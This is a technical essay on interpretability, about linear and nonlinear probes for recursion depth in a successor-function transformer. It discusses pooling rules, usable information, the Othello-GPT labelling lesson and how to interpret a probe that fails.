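The encoder's layers can break this tie in two ways. First, the feed-forward networks process each token separately, but they are nonlinear, so they can turn "X0 in the lowest place" into a feature of its own. The average would then record which symbol is in each place, and a linear classifier could compute the depth from that, as it can from concatenated states. Second, attention can copy information between tokens. If every token attends to the lowest one, every state contains the lowest symbol, so averaging does not dilute it.

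What a linear probe can find in the average of n token states hᵢ follows from a simple identity:

w · (1/n) Σ hᵢ = (1/n) Σ w · hᵢ

A linear probe on the averaged state in effect scores every token with the same weights w and averages the scores. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) defines its mean probe as this average. When many tokens share a feature, their contributions add up, but a feature present in only one of n tokens shrinks to 1/n of its size.

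The table compares three ways an encoder could store depth, assuming that each feature has size 1 wherever it is present. The figures come from simple arithmetic, not from any of the papers.

| How the encoder stores depth | Size in the average | 17-token number of depth 6 |
|---|---|---|
| A code for the depth on every token | 1 | 1.00 |
| A mark on each X1 that triggers a self-call | d/n | 0.35 |
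| A code for the depth on the boundary token only | 1/n | 0.06 |

Averaging n token states shrinks a signal carried by one token by a factor of n. The probe can compensate with larger weights, unless a penalty on large weights prevents it, but noise from the other tokens is a bigger problem because larger weights amplify it too. If the states vary independently along the same direction, averaging reduces this noise by a factor of only about √n. The signal-to-noise ratio therefore falls by a factor of about √n, which is about four for 17 tokens and more than six for 41.

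In *Pool Me Wisely*, Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues (2025) proved a related upper bound on how far a small change in a transformer's input can move its combined output. The bound for the average is 1/√n times the single-token bound, and the bound for the sum is √n times it. These bounds limit how far the output can move but don't measure how much information it contains. At a fixed length, the sum is n times the average, so a linear classifier can do equally well with either, even though their bounds differ by a factor of n.

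### Marks on many tokens

Marks on the X1s that trigger self-calls are an intermediate case. Like the carry flag, they give an average from which a linear probe can read the depth at a fixed length, but the averages for neighbouring depths differ by only 1/n. A probe on 17-token numbers might therefore separate depth 0 from depth 6 and still confuse depth 5 with depth 6. A table of which depths the probe confuses would show this pattern, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy.

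When sequences vary in length, averaging over tokens gives the proportion of marks rather than their number. For example, two marks among four tokens and four marks among eight both average to one half. *What Softmax Throws Away* (2026) describes the same weakness in attention over graphs, which cannot distinguish collections that contain the same elements in different numbers. One published remedy is to add an unweighted sum or the number of elements.

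The successor encoding happens to supply the number of elements by itself. Every number contains exactly one 01, so the vector for 01 appears in the average with weight 1/n. If the states have one direction for the mark and another for the symbol 01, a linear probe can give depth class k the score

2k · (d/n) − k² · (1/n) = (d² − (d − k)²)/n

This is the earlier scoring rule for depth, with every score divided by n, so it still favours the correct class at any length. Including padding tokens in the average only changes the divisor from n to the total number of tokens. In principle, a probe could therefore read marks of this kind from averages of any length, but the correct class wins by only 1/n, and long inputs or heavy padding make that margin easy to lose.

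If a probe on averaged states fails, that is therefore good evidence against a depth signal on every token, provided that the same probing code finds such a signal when one is planted. It is also evidence, though weaker, against marks on the recursive segment, especially if the probe can't separate even very different depths. It provides almost no evidence about a depth signal on the boundary token alone, or about a boundary search in the decoder.

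The same applies to the head constructor. The lowest token's state very probably still distinguishes X0 from X1, as its input vector does, but that state makes up only 1/n of the average. Zhang and colleagues report accuracies of 0.51 to 0.66, which suggests that the encoder does not copy the head constructor to most tokens. The network could still have a pattern classifier, because a classifier needs the head constructor in only one place.

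### Labels for single tokens

A per-token probe avoids the dilution that comes from averaging, but it needs a label for every token. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for labelling tokens above the boundary, and the choice of rule largely determines what a given accuracy means.

The next table shows four possible rules applied to 27, written in reverse order as X1 X1 X0 X1 01. The last column gives the best accuracy on 17-bit numbers, with their natural mix of depths, for a classifier that uses only a token's own symbol and its distance from the low end. These figures also come from counting, not from a paper.

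| Rule for tokens outside the recursive segment | Labels for 27 | Accuracy from symbol and position |
|---|---|---|
| "Not reached" above the boundary | 0, 1, 2, –, – | 94.1% |
| Zero, with the segment counted from 1 | 1, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 97.1% |
| The depth at which the recursion stopped | 0, 1, 2, 2, 2 | 52.9% |
| Leave these tokens out | 1, 2 | 100% |

Under the zero rule, a symbol and its position are usually enough to determine whether it is inside the segment. On ordinary numbers, an X0 or 01 is always outside the segment, an X1 at the lowest place is always inside it, and a higher X1 is more often outside than inside, apart from a tie at the second-lowest place. A classifier that uses only symbol and position makes about one mistake in every two numbers.

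Labelling the upper tokens with the final depth makes it much easier to see what the encoder contributes, because a token's own symbol doesn't help predict the label. But this rule only suits an encoder that passes the total upwards, as a counter might. A network that marks the recursive segment perfectly but doesn't pass the depth to the upper tokens would score poorly.

Most of Zhang and colleagues' encoder probes scored 0.23 to 0.25, below all of these baselines. The researchers may have balanced the classes or used another rule, or the random padding may have hidden each token's distance from the low end.

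Pooling accuracy over all tokens also brings back a form of dilution. Suppose every token of a 17-token number is labelled with the number's total depth, and seven depths are equally common. If the boundary token encodes the depth perfectly and the others encode nothing, one correct answer and 16 guesses give an accuracy of 19.3%, compared with 14.3% for guessing on every token. The pooled result looks like a near-failure even though the depth can be read perfectly from one token. Accuracy should therefore be reported separately for the lowest token, the recursive segment, the boundary, the tokens above it and the final 01.

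Separate classifiers for these positions are also useful, because different tokens may store the same property in different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) fitted directions to language models' last-token states, then used them to score every token of a text and kept the highest score. Performance fell in every case. The paper attributes the drop to directions not transferring between positions, and notes that directions fitted to all tokens might have done better.

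### Which single token to probe

A network that computes depth might store it at only one token. The boundary is a natural candidate because a counter stops there, but it is a poor place to probe because the experimenter, by choosing that token, has in effect already done the boundary search. In reverse order without padding, the boundary of a number of depth d is always at position d + 1, so its positional encoding reveals the depth before the encoder has computed anything. The same happens in natural order at any fixed length.

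The lowest token has a milder version of this problem, since an X0 there means depth 0.

The 01 token gives a much cleaner test. Its symbol is always the same, and so is its position when length and padding are fixed, so its input vector is identical for 14, 13 and 11. If a probe on its output state can separate these numbers, attention must have brought in information from other tokens. An end marker has the same advantages if the input includes one. However, training doesn't particularly favor storing the depth at either token, so if a probe fails there, the depth could still be stored elsewhere.

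In decoder-only language models, tokens cannot attend to later ones, so only the last token can draw on the whole text. Training the model to predict the next word also encourages it to collect information there. *PoolBench* (Agarwal, 2026) compared 19 pooling rules, which combine token states into one vector. The first token scored 0.502 in area under the ROC curve, which is about chance, while the last token scored 0.764. In the successor encoder, every token can attend to every other, so neither the first nor the last token has this advantage.

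### Maximum, concatenation and learned attention

If we don't know where the encoder stores depth, we can score every token and keep the highest score, so that averaging doesn't dilute a strong signal at one token. Some papers instead take the maximum of each coordinate across tokens, which can combine coordinates from different tokens into one vector. We can also concatenate all the states and give each position its own weights. For 17 tokens and seven depth classes, this takes 15,232 weights, compared with 896 for the averaged probe, and it requires the numbers to be aligned at their least significant digit.

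Learned attention pooling needs fewer parameters. *ReLope* (2026) uses a single learned query vector to score every token, turns the scores into weights with softmax and takes the weighted sum of the states. This adds only one parameter per coordinate of the state. The query starts near zero, so the probe begins close to plain averaging and gradually learns which tokens to weight more heavily.

Max-pooled and attention-pooled probes can solve the successor task themselves. Suppose the numbers are written in reverse order from a fixed position, and a probe scores each X0 as 100 and every other symbol as 0, then subtracts the token's distance from the low end. In 23, which is X1 X1 X1 X0 01, the highest score is 97, at the lowest zero. For any number with a boundary, the maximum is 100 minus the recursion depth. Both terms are approximately weighted sums of the input vector's entries, so the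 probe can find the depth even if the encoder hasn't computed it. An attention-pooled probe can do the same by putting its weight on the lowest X0 and reading off the position.

A success with either method therefore means little until the same probe has failed on the input vectors. A sensible order is to try the average first, then separate probes on fixed tokens, and finally learned attention, running each probe on the input vectors as well.

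### Comparisons of pooling rules

Most published comparisons concern language models and broad properties of text, and the differences are often small. Agarwal tested 17 concepts in three decoder-only models and found mean scores of 0.780 for a hierarchical rule based on windows of tokens, 0.770 for the average, 0.764 for the last token and 0.748 for the maximum. The ranking barely changed between layers. On concepts of medium difficulty, the hierarchical rule scored 0.042 to 0.113 higher than the last token.

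*Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (2025) compares pooling rules on two datasets, but it also trains the language model, which can learn to put information in the states the rule uses. Its figures are therefore less relevant to probes on frozen models. Ennadir and colleagues compared six rules across several pretrained models, including BERT, an encoder in which all tokens can attend to each other.

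| Source and task | Single token | Average | Maximum | Learned attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agarwal, 17 concepts, area under the ROC curve | 0.764 | 0.770 | 0.748 | – |
| Ennadir and colleagues, BERT, intent of banking queries, accuracy | 77.2% | 85.1% | 80.8% | 86.6% |
| Ennadir and colleagues, GPT-2, next word among top ten guesses | 84.6% | 38.8% | 36.0% | 53.3% |
| *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification*, two datasets, F1 | 0.853, 0.866 | 0.864, 0.851 | 0.834, 0.840 | – |

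In the two rows from Ennadir and colleagues, the effect of averaging depends on where the information is. Many words in a banking query carry information about its intent, so averaging helps. The information for predicting the next word is concentrated in the last state, and averaging destroys most of it. When the researchers let a model learn a fixed weight for each position, the weights became nearly uniform for text classification and concentrated on the last token for next-word prediction. Recursion depth could resemble either case, depending on whether the encoder marks the whole recursive segment or only its boundary.

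Other results fit this explanation. *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) found that the last token worked best for detecting environmental content, while taking the maximum over tokens worked best for social and governance content. The paper suggests that the latter two depend on a few strong signals, which averaging dilutes. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026), averaging only the last five or ten tokens often matched the last token alone on one dataset but often did worse on another. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) probed for combinations of colour and shape in images. Probes on averaged states reached test accuracies of 88.3%, 73.2% and 88.8% in three models, against 50% for guessing, but attention pooling did better.

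With Llama 3 8B, a larger language model, learned attention reached only 51.1% accuracy on the banking queries, with a standard deviation of 34.3 points between runs, while the plain average reached 87.6%. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) found that softmax weights also caused false alarms on long inputs. The paper replaces these weights with a hard maximum for each attention head when the probe is in use, so that a long harmless context does not dilute a short harmful passage.

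Averaged states work best for properties that are spread over a whole text. In Agarwal's comparison, bureaucratic style scored 0.945 and code documentation 0.948, averaged over models and pooling rules. Raja and Vats (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs*, used averaged final-layer states to predict whether a prompt asked for sentiment analysis, addition or factual question answering. Accuracy was 67% for distilgpt2, 60% for gpt2 and 73% for gpt2-medium, all clearly above the 33% expected from guessing among equal classes. They describe this as a consistent improvement with scale, but gpt2 did worse than the smaller distilgpt2. A prompt's task affects most of its words, whereas two binary numbers with very different recursion depths can differ in only one bit.

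The hardest concepts in Agarwal's comparison are closer to the successor task. They include causation, contrast and hedging, which depend on a few words such as connectives. Agarwal made the negative examples by rewriting the same passages without those words. Scores were around 0.4 with every type of pooling, and Agarwal concludes that the models' states represent these concepts too poorly for any pooling rule to help.

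That conclusion seems too strong. A lack of information should give scores near 0.5, and 0.39 for causation is well below that. The score may be this low because the two versions of a passage ended up in different cross-validation folds, which can push scores below chance, as with 26 and 27 in the successor task. Dilution could also contribute, because removing a few connectives barely changes the average of 300 to 500 tokens. A probe on the connective's own state would test whether the information was missing.

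Sometimes no single token has enough information. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) argues that each state contains only a compressed version of its context, so combining states can recover a signal that no single position retains. For example, if the tokens in the recursive segment are marked, each marked token shows only that it belongs to the segment, but the average shows how many such tokens there are.

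### Layers and components

The successor encoder has only five places to probe, the input vectors and the output of each attention and feed-forward part, so we can probe them all instead of guessing the best layer. Results from the final output deserve the most weight because the decoder receives nothing else from the encoder. A variable that is readable after the first layer but not after the second could have helped to compute something else, though the decoder cannot easily use it.

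Testing probes at many layers and tokens risks picking a lucky result. With seven equal classes and 1,000 test inputs, the best of 40 useless probes would score about 2.4 percentage points above chance on average, if their errors were independent. The layer and token should therefore be chosen on separate data. Agarwal also chose each model's layer by how well plain averaging scored on the training data, so that the choice would not favour whichever rule scored best.

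The decoder's state before its first cross-attention, at the step that produces the first symbol of the number, can serve as a control. At that point the decoder has only the start marker and any padding it has already copied, so its state cannot depend on the number and a probe for depth must score at chance. The decoder first receives information about the number through cross-attention. If depth is readable immediately afterwards but not in any encoder state, the decoder probably computed it while retrieving that information.

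The decoder can find the boundary's position quite easily at the first decoding step. The query in the first cross-attention layer is then the same for every number with the same padding, so each head works like learned attention pooling. A head that gives most weight to the lowest X0 retrieves the boundary's position, and the encoder only needs to supply symbols and positions. An attention-pooled probe on the encoder output therefore shows roughly what one cross-attention head could extract. If this probe succeeds where averaged and per-token probes fail, the depth was available to the decoder even though the encoder had not computed it.

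A sharp search of this kind should show up in the attention maps as a head that concentrates on the boundary. Zhang and colleagues found the successor models' cross-attention "not interesting", which is some evidence against such a head, but they looked at the maps by eye and do not report a measurement.

Later decoder states are harder to interpret because the output starts to show the recursion depth. In reverse order, the successor of 23 is X0 X0 X0 X1 01. Once the decoder has written the X1, the three zeros before it show that the depth is 3, and a probe can succeed by reading the output. The informative states come before that X1, but the decoder doesn't need the depth at those steps, so a failed probe would not be surprising.

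In natural order, the output for 24 is 01 X1 X0 X0 X0, and the state at X1 is the most informative because all the zeros are still to come. The decoder needs information there about where the output ends, and the distance to that point equals the depth. Using inputs of a single length would spoil this test, since the position of X1 would determine the depth. The lengths and padding should vary so that each position of X1 occurs equally often with each depth.

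Zhang and colleagues probed only the final decoder layer and reported one accuracy per model for all output positions combined. Their accuracy of 0.54 in natural order could therefore come from a decoder that computes the depth in advance or from one that counts the zeros it has already written.

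## How to read a probe that fails

Zhang and colleagues conclude from their probes' failure that the encoder states contain no information about the current recursion depth. Correct answers from the model are enough to prove that this can't be literally true.

### What correct answers imply

The depth of an input equals the number of zeros at the low end of its correct output, except when the input's bits are all ones. For example, the successor of 23 has three zeros at the low end, so 23 has depth three. If the bits are all ones, the zeros in the output run up to the 01, as in X0 X0 X0 01, and the depth is one less than the number of zeros.

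Because the decoder receives the input only through the encoder states and always picks the most probable token, identical states lead to identical outputs. If two numbers of different depths had the same encoder states, the model would get at least one of them wrong. So on the inputs the model answers correctly, the encoder states taken together must determine the depth. The model's own decoder, combined with a rule for counting zeros, is a classifier that extracts it.

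This argument doesn't apply to the average of the states or to any single state, because the decoder can attend to each state separately. It also doesn't apply to wrong answers, such as those of the natural-order models on all-ones numbers.

A bigger problem is that the same argument applies to every property of the input number. No two numbers have the same successor, so the states of a correct model determine the whole input, and therefore whether the number is prime. This doesn't mean the encoder tests for primes. The argument would also hold for an encoder that passed on its input vectors unchanged, because the decoder could still find the boundary by itself. Correct answers show that the states contain the information needed to compute the depth, but not whether the encoder has done any of that computation.

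### Usable information

Mutual information, the standard measure of information, can't capture this difference. It is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces the uncertainty about another, for an observer who can carry out any computation. With natural frequencies, the uncertainty about the depth is 2 bits. Knowing the raw input removes all of it, and so does knowing the encoder states of a correct model. No computation on the input can increase its mutual information with the depth, so by this measure the encoder adds no information about the depth.

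Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited observer with a limited one. They fix a set V of allowed classifiers, which they call a predictive family. Each classifier f in V assigns a probability to every possible label, and V must include classifiers that ignore their input. The usable information that a state h provides about a label y is

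I_V(h → y) = H_V(y) − H_V(y | h)

Here H_V(y | h) is the lowest average of −log f[h](y) that any classifier in V can reach, and H_V(y) is the lowest average without access to h. If V contains all functions, H_V(y) − H_V(y | h) is the ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear probes, H_V(y | h) is the cross-entropy of the best one.

Computation can create usable information. In Xu and colleagues' example, an encrypted message about an opponent's plans has as much mutual information with the plans as the plain text does, but an observer who can't break the cipher can use almost none of it until someone decrypts the message. Similarly, an encoder would create usable information for a linear probe if it turned the scattered bits of a number into a depth the probe could read.

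A probe's result also depends on whether the states are averaged or concatenated. In the matched set of 17-bit numbers, seven depths are equally common, so the uncertainty about the depth is 2.81 bits. By a short calculation that is not from any of the papers, a linear probe can recover none of these bits from the average of the raw input vectors but all of them from the same vectors concatenated, even though the encoder has not processed the vectors in either case.

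An experiment can only estimate usable information. The estimate from test data tends to be too low, because the fitted probe cannot outperform the best probe in V. Training data tends to give too high an estimate, because the probe was fitted to those examples. If training finds the best fit, the true value usually lies between the two estimates.

Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error of the estimate from training data. For N examples, and for classifiers whose log-probabilities stay between −B and B, the error is at most

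4R + 2B √(2 ln(1/δ)/N)

with probability at least 1 − 2δ. R measures how well the family can fit random noise, and it typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Suppose a probe never gives any label a probability below 1%, so that B is 4.6. For a guarantee with 95% probability, the second term alone is then about 1.1 bits with 1,000 examples and 0.11 bits with 100,000. Real errors are usually much smaller than such worst-case limits. Still, with 1,000 examples the theorem could not exclude a substantial part of the 2.81 bits.

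*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* describes a conditional measure of the information a state adds beyond some other variable. The 2026 paper does not discuss recursion, but for a depth probe the other variable could be the count of ones.

A failed probe shows only that this family of probes, trained on these encoder states with this much data, did not predict the label better than the baselines.

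### The possible explanations, in order

Any of those conditions could explain the failure. The table lists the explanations in the order to test them. The first checks take little effort, and the later ones mean little until the probe has passed the earlier ones.

| Explanation | Check |
|---|---|
| Badly fitted probe | Compare training accuracy with a constant guess, and run the positive controls |
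| Too little data | Add examples until training and test accuracy meet |
| Wrong label | Probe for related variables, and fit separate probes on subsets of the data |
| Wrong token or pooling | Probe fixed tokens separately |
| Wrong layer | Probe the output of every layer and component |
| Nonlinear encoding | Fit a small nonlinear probe to both trained and untrained encoders |
| Variable never computed | No direct check, but more likely once the other explanations have failed |

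A linear probe with offsets can always match the best constant guess by setting its weights to zero. If its training cross-entropy is worse than that of the best constant guess, the fitting procedure has failed, whatever the states contain. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, avoid this risk by calculating their linear decoder directly with a least-squares formula.

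When a linear probe fails, researchers should check the label before trying a nonlinear probe, as the best-known failed probe shows.

### Othello-GPT

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must enclose at least one line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million random games. It received only the list of moves and had to predict a legal next move. Its top prediction was illegal in just 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training.

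A network that plays this well must have information about the board, much as a correct successor model must have information about the depth. Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Their linear probes never got below 20% error, while probes with one hidden layer got down to 1.7%. They concluded that if the network represents the board, the representation "does not have a simple linear form".

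*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) used the same network but replaced the labels "black" and "white" with "mine" for discs belonging to the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent's. Linear probes then reached 99.6% accuracy. The table gives the best accuracy at any layer in each paper.

| Probe and labels | Li and colleagues | Nanda and colleagues |
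|---|---|---|
| Linear; black, white, empty | 79.6% | 75.0% |
| One hidden layer; black, white, empty | 98.3% | 98.7% |
| Linear; mine, yours, empty | – | 99.6% |
| Linear, untrained network | 73.3% | 37% |

(The 37% is odd. Always guessing "empty" is right about 53% of the time in Li and colleagues' data, so this baseline probe was probably badly fitted or scored differently. The comparison between the two sets of labels doesn't depend on it.)

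The linear probes' accuracies of 75% to 80% are close to what a probe would score by recognising every empty square and guessing the colour of every disc. Such a probe would be right on the 53% of squares that are empty and on half of the rest, or about 76.5% in total. This rough calculation suggests that the linear probes had learned almost nothing about colour. Li and colleagues point out that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the list of moves.

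The linear probe failed on the colour labels because a disc's colour depends on the product of two features. Suppose the state has one direction, m, which is +1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours", and another, t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc is black when m · t is +1 and white when it is −1, so black discs have the values (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and white discs have (1, −1) or (−1, 1). For any weighted sum of m and t, the scores of the two black cases add up to zero, and so do those of the two white cases. The black cases therefore can't both score higher than the white ones, so no linear probe can separate the colours, even though m and t are each encoded linearly.

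Nanda calls this a "pathological example for linear probes" in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He found the right label by noticing a neuron in the network that responded to opposite colours on odd and even moves. A probe trained only on odd moves, or only on even ones, predicted black and white almost perfectly. It also transferred reasonably well to the other moves if he reversed its output.

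A probe can fail because its label is wrong. If the probe fails on the full dataset but works on subsets, the label probably combines the variable that the network stores with whatever distinguishes the subsets.

The nonlinear probes' hidden layer lowered the best error by 18.7 percentage points on the trained network but by only 1.3 on an untrained one. This control shows that the probes relied on something the network had learned, but the network may not have computed the colours. Nanda suspects that the probes read m and t and multiplied them themselves.

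Later work supports the result. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* compared both sets of labels again, and the accuracy of its linear probes for "mine" and "yours" rose from 90.8% at the first layer to 99.5% at the last. The 2023 paper also reports that a linear probe works on an Othello network with a single layer. A lack of data was not the problem either, since Nanda and colleagues had 3.5 million games and their probes converged after about 100,000 samples.

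### Circles and helices

Some variables take a curved shape in a network's states. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* that the language models GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week on a circle, in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that never occur together. A single direction can't represent a circle because a circle needs two coordinates.

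This does not mean that a linear probe fails on a circle. If a day has the angle θ, the probe can give day k the score

cos(θ − θ_k) = cos θ cos θ_k + sin θ sin θ_k

Each day's score is a weighted sum of the state's two coordinates, cos θ and sin θ, and the correct day scores highest. A linear probe could read recursion depth from a circle in the same way if the noise is small. The correct depth scores 1, and its neighbours score 0.62 with seven depths but 0.93 with 17, so less noise is needed to cause an error when there are more depths.

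Linear probes do fail on other labels, such as whether a month's number is odd or even. The months also lie on a circle, and odd and even months alternate around it, so no straight line separates them. A linear probe could identify every month but still fail to classify them as odd or even. Engels and colleagues describe their features as linear in that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace, and nonlinear only in that they need more than one dimension.

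Numbers have a more complicated shape. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the state h for a number a as

h = C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

where C is a matrix fitted to the states. The first entry is a straight line and each value of T adds a circle, so they call the shape a generalised helix. They chose the periods after a Fourier analysis of GPT-J's states for the numbers 0 to 360 showed strong components at 2, 5 and 10. The period of 2 makes it easy for a linear probe to read whether a number is odd, because cos(πa) is 1 for even numbers and −1 for odd ones. A network with only the line and the circle of period 100 would still encode every number, but a linear probe for odd and even would fail.

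The successor models have circles built in, because their positional encodings consist of sines and cosines. Suppose a state contains the position p of the boundary and the position q of the last digit. A linear probe can find the distance between them as long as the slow, nearly straight waves are present. If the encoder keeps only the faster waves, the distance takes the form

cos(ω(q − p)) = cos ωq cos ωp + sin ωq sin ωp

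where ω is the frequency of the wave. This is a sum of products, which a linear probe can't compute. Attention scores are dot products, so they could use such a distance directly. This would be a truly nonlinear encoding of the depth, but nobody has shown that the successor models have one.

Later work has made the weekday circle look less continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that times of day shift the state towards neighbouring days, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the states form seven separate clusters with almost nothing in between. The time of day moved a state by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it by similar amounts. Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart.

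The time of day was easy to find outside the plane of the weekdays. In these prompts, it dominated the direction along which the states varied most, which was almost at right angles to that plane. Someone who had looked only in the plane could have concluded that the model barely represents the time of day. Searching for recursion depth along one expected direction, or in one expected shape, has the same weakness, whereas a linear probe searches all directions at once.

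### How powerful a probe should be

Researchers disagree about what to do after a linear probe fails, and Spiridonov and colleagues summarise the two positions. Some want the simplest possible probe, so that a success can be attributed to the representation. Others want the most powerful one, because a weak probe underestimates the information in the representation.

We learn little from applying the most powerful probe to a correct successor model, because the model's correct answers already imply that an unrestricted classifier with all the states could find the depth. Such a probe is more informative for language, where nobody knows in advance whether a state determines the label.

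The concept of usable information settles part of the dispute, because the amount of usable information depends on the family of probes, and no family gives the one true value. What remains in dispute is which family matters. For an encoder, it is reasonable to choose probes that can do roughly what the next part of the network can do with the states.

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) proposes a different criterion. Rotating, stretching or shifting the states must leave the family of probes unchanged, since these changes don't affect what the states can represent. Linear probes meet this requirement, and so do quadratic probes, which also use the products of pairs of coordinates. Quadratic probes are a sensible next step here because reading Othello's colour labels or the distance between two wave-coded positions requires such products. With 128 coordinates, a quadratic probe has 8,385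 weights per class instead of 129, so it needs many more examples.

Several recent papers try increasingly powerful decoders in turn. *Steerable but Not Decodable* examines 72 combinations of model and task. The logit lens, which applies the model's own output layer to a hidden state, decoded 61 of them, and a tuned version decoded one more. A small neural network decoded another five, and none of these methods decoded the remaining five. Comparing the network with a control task showed that six apparent successes came from the probe's own ability to learn.

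*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines the "probe gap" as a neural network's accuracy minus a linear readout's, and treats a large gap as a sign of nonlinear encoding. A large gap can also be a sign of a wrong label, as it was for the labels black and white in Othello-GPT.

Sometimes linear and more complex probes all fail on the same cases. *The Perception-Physics Paradox* (2026) probed a frozen vision model for physical quantities, and its linear probe did much worse on intense cases than on moderate ones. A two-layer network and a small transformer showed the same weakness, so the model's states probably separate the intense cases poorly.

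### The successor probes

A bad fit remains a serious possibility for the successor probes. The averaged depth probes of Zhang and colleagues were right on only 20% to 22% of their training examples. If depths occurred at their natural frequencies, always guessing the most common depth would have scored far higher, so the probes must have been badly fitted. If the examples were 17-bit numbers split equally among seven depth classes, predicting depth from the number of ones would still have scored higher, at 24%. The per-token decoder probe did better, which suggests that the fitting procedure worked in at least one setting.

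Too little data is a less likely explanation. More examples usually raise test accuracy and lower training accuracy, so a well-fitted averaged probe would probably have scored between the 13% test accuracy and the 22% training accuracy. A larger dataset might have revealed a weak signal, but probably not a strong one.

A depth probe may well fail because depth is the wrong label. The algorithms that Zhang and colleagues reconstructed use positions, and with random padding, a token's position no longer determines the recursion depth. In reverse order with five padding tokens, the boundary of 23 is at position 9 and the depth is 3. With two padding tokens, the boundary moves to position 6, but the depth is still 3. An encoder could mark the boundary's position clearly without subtracting the padding, and a depth probe would then do badly. Position would be the better label, as "mine" and "yours"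 were for Othello. To test this, one could probe for the boundary's position, or probe for depth separately at each amount of padding.

The choice of tokens is only partly resolved because the per-token accuracies are pooled over all positions. The choice of layer matters less because Zhang and colleagues probed the encoder's final output.

The experiments included no nonlinear probes, so the encoder may also represent the depth nonlinearly. Or the encoder may never compute the depth, if the decoder finds the boundary through cross-attention. The published results can't distinguish this explanation from a wrong label or a bad fit.

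### When a failure is good evidence

A failed probe can still be evidence that the encoder lacks the variable. The strength of that evidence depends on how often the probe would have succeeded if the variable had been there. Suppose tests with a planted signal show that a probe detects a depth variable of the expected strength 95% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that the encoder has such a variable should lower the probability to 5% after a failure. If the probe detects the signal only 30% of the time, the probability falls to 42%. This calculation isn't possible for the published experiment, because nobody has measured how often its probes would have detected a depth variable.

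There are also reasons to expect a variable that the network uses to be linearly readable. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) attributes the success of linear readouts in a surprisingly wide range of settings to constraints in the architecture. One such constraint in the successor models is that cross-attention multiplies each encoder state by a fixed matrix before passing it to the decoder, so any weighted sum of the result is also a weighted sum of the original state. If no linear probe can read the depth from an encoder state, attending to that state alone can't give the decoder a linearly readable depth either. The decoder would have to compute it by comparing several tokens or with its own feed-forward networks.

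A representation in Othello-GPT that seemed nonlinear turned out to be linear, which makes a linear probe's failure more informative. But the linear probe succeeded only after researchers found the variable that the network uses. Nobody has tried the obvious alternative variables for the successor models, so a failure there could mean that the probe targeted the wrong one.

A linear probe can also miss variables that are encoded linearly. Networks sometimes store more features than they have dimensions (superposition), and the overlapping directions interfere with each other. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) gives this as one reason why probe accuracy is "neither necessary nor sufficient evidence" for a linear representation. The paper still accepts that low scores rule out a linear model of the variables tested, but not other structure. For example, *A Survey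 on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes a nonlinear probe that recovered sentence syntax more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages.

The successor encoder handles only three symbols and one simple task, so its 128 dimensions are less likely to be crowded with features than a language model's. If a well-fitted probe with plenty of data failed at every token and layer, and the same code detected a weak planted signal, it would be hard to argue that the encoder keeps an explicit, linear count of the recursion depth. This would be evidence against an encoder that runs a counter and stores the total, but the decoder could still be searching for the boundary.

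## Tasks in which probes have found depth

Linear probes have recovered depth, or something close to it, from transformers trained on other tasks. Nested brackets are the best-studied of these tasks, and multi-digit addition is the most similar to the successor function because it involves carrying. These results show that linear probing can work on small transformers, but depth is easier to compute in these tasks than it is for a successor model.

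### Brackets and running counts

A Dyck language is the set of all correctly nested bracket strings. Dyck-1 has one type of bracket. In Dyck languages with several types, each closing bracket must be the same type as the most recent unclosed bracket, so [()] is correct and ([)] is not. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) defines the depth at any point as the number of opening brackets so far minus the number of closing brackets.

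Bracket depth does not depend on the order of the earlier brackets. The strings `(()` and `()(` both contain two opening brackets and one closing bracket, and both end at depth 1. A transformer can therefore compute depth with an attention head that gives every token so far the same weight. If opening brackets have the value 1 and closing brackets have the value −1, the head's output after t tokens is depth/t.

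| Token | ( | [ | { | } | ] | ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Uniform attention | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 |

The output is the same for the first three tokens even though the depth rises from 1 to 3, so the network also needs the number of tokens read so far. A start marker can provide this, because its weight in the average is one over the number of tokens. A linear probe can then combine the output with this weight, as it can use the weight of the 01 symbol in a successor model's averaged states. As in that case, the correct depth scores highest, by a margin that shrinks as the string gets longer.

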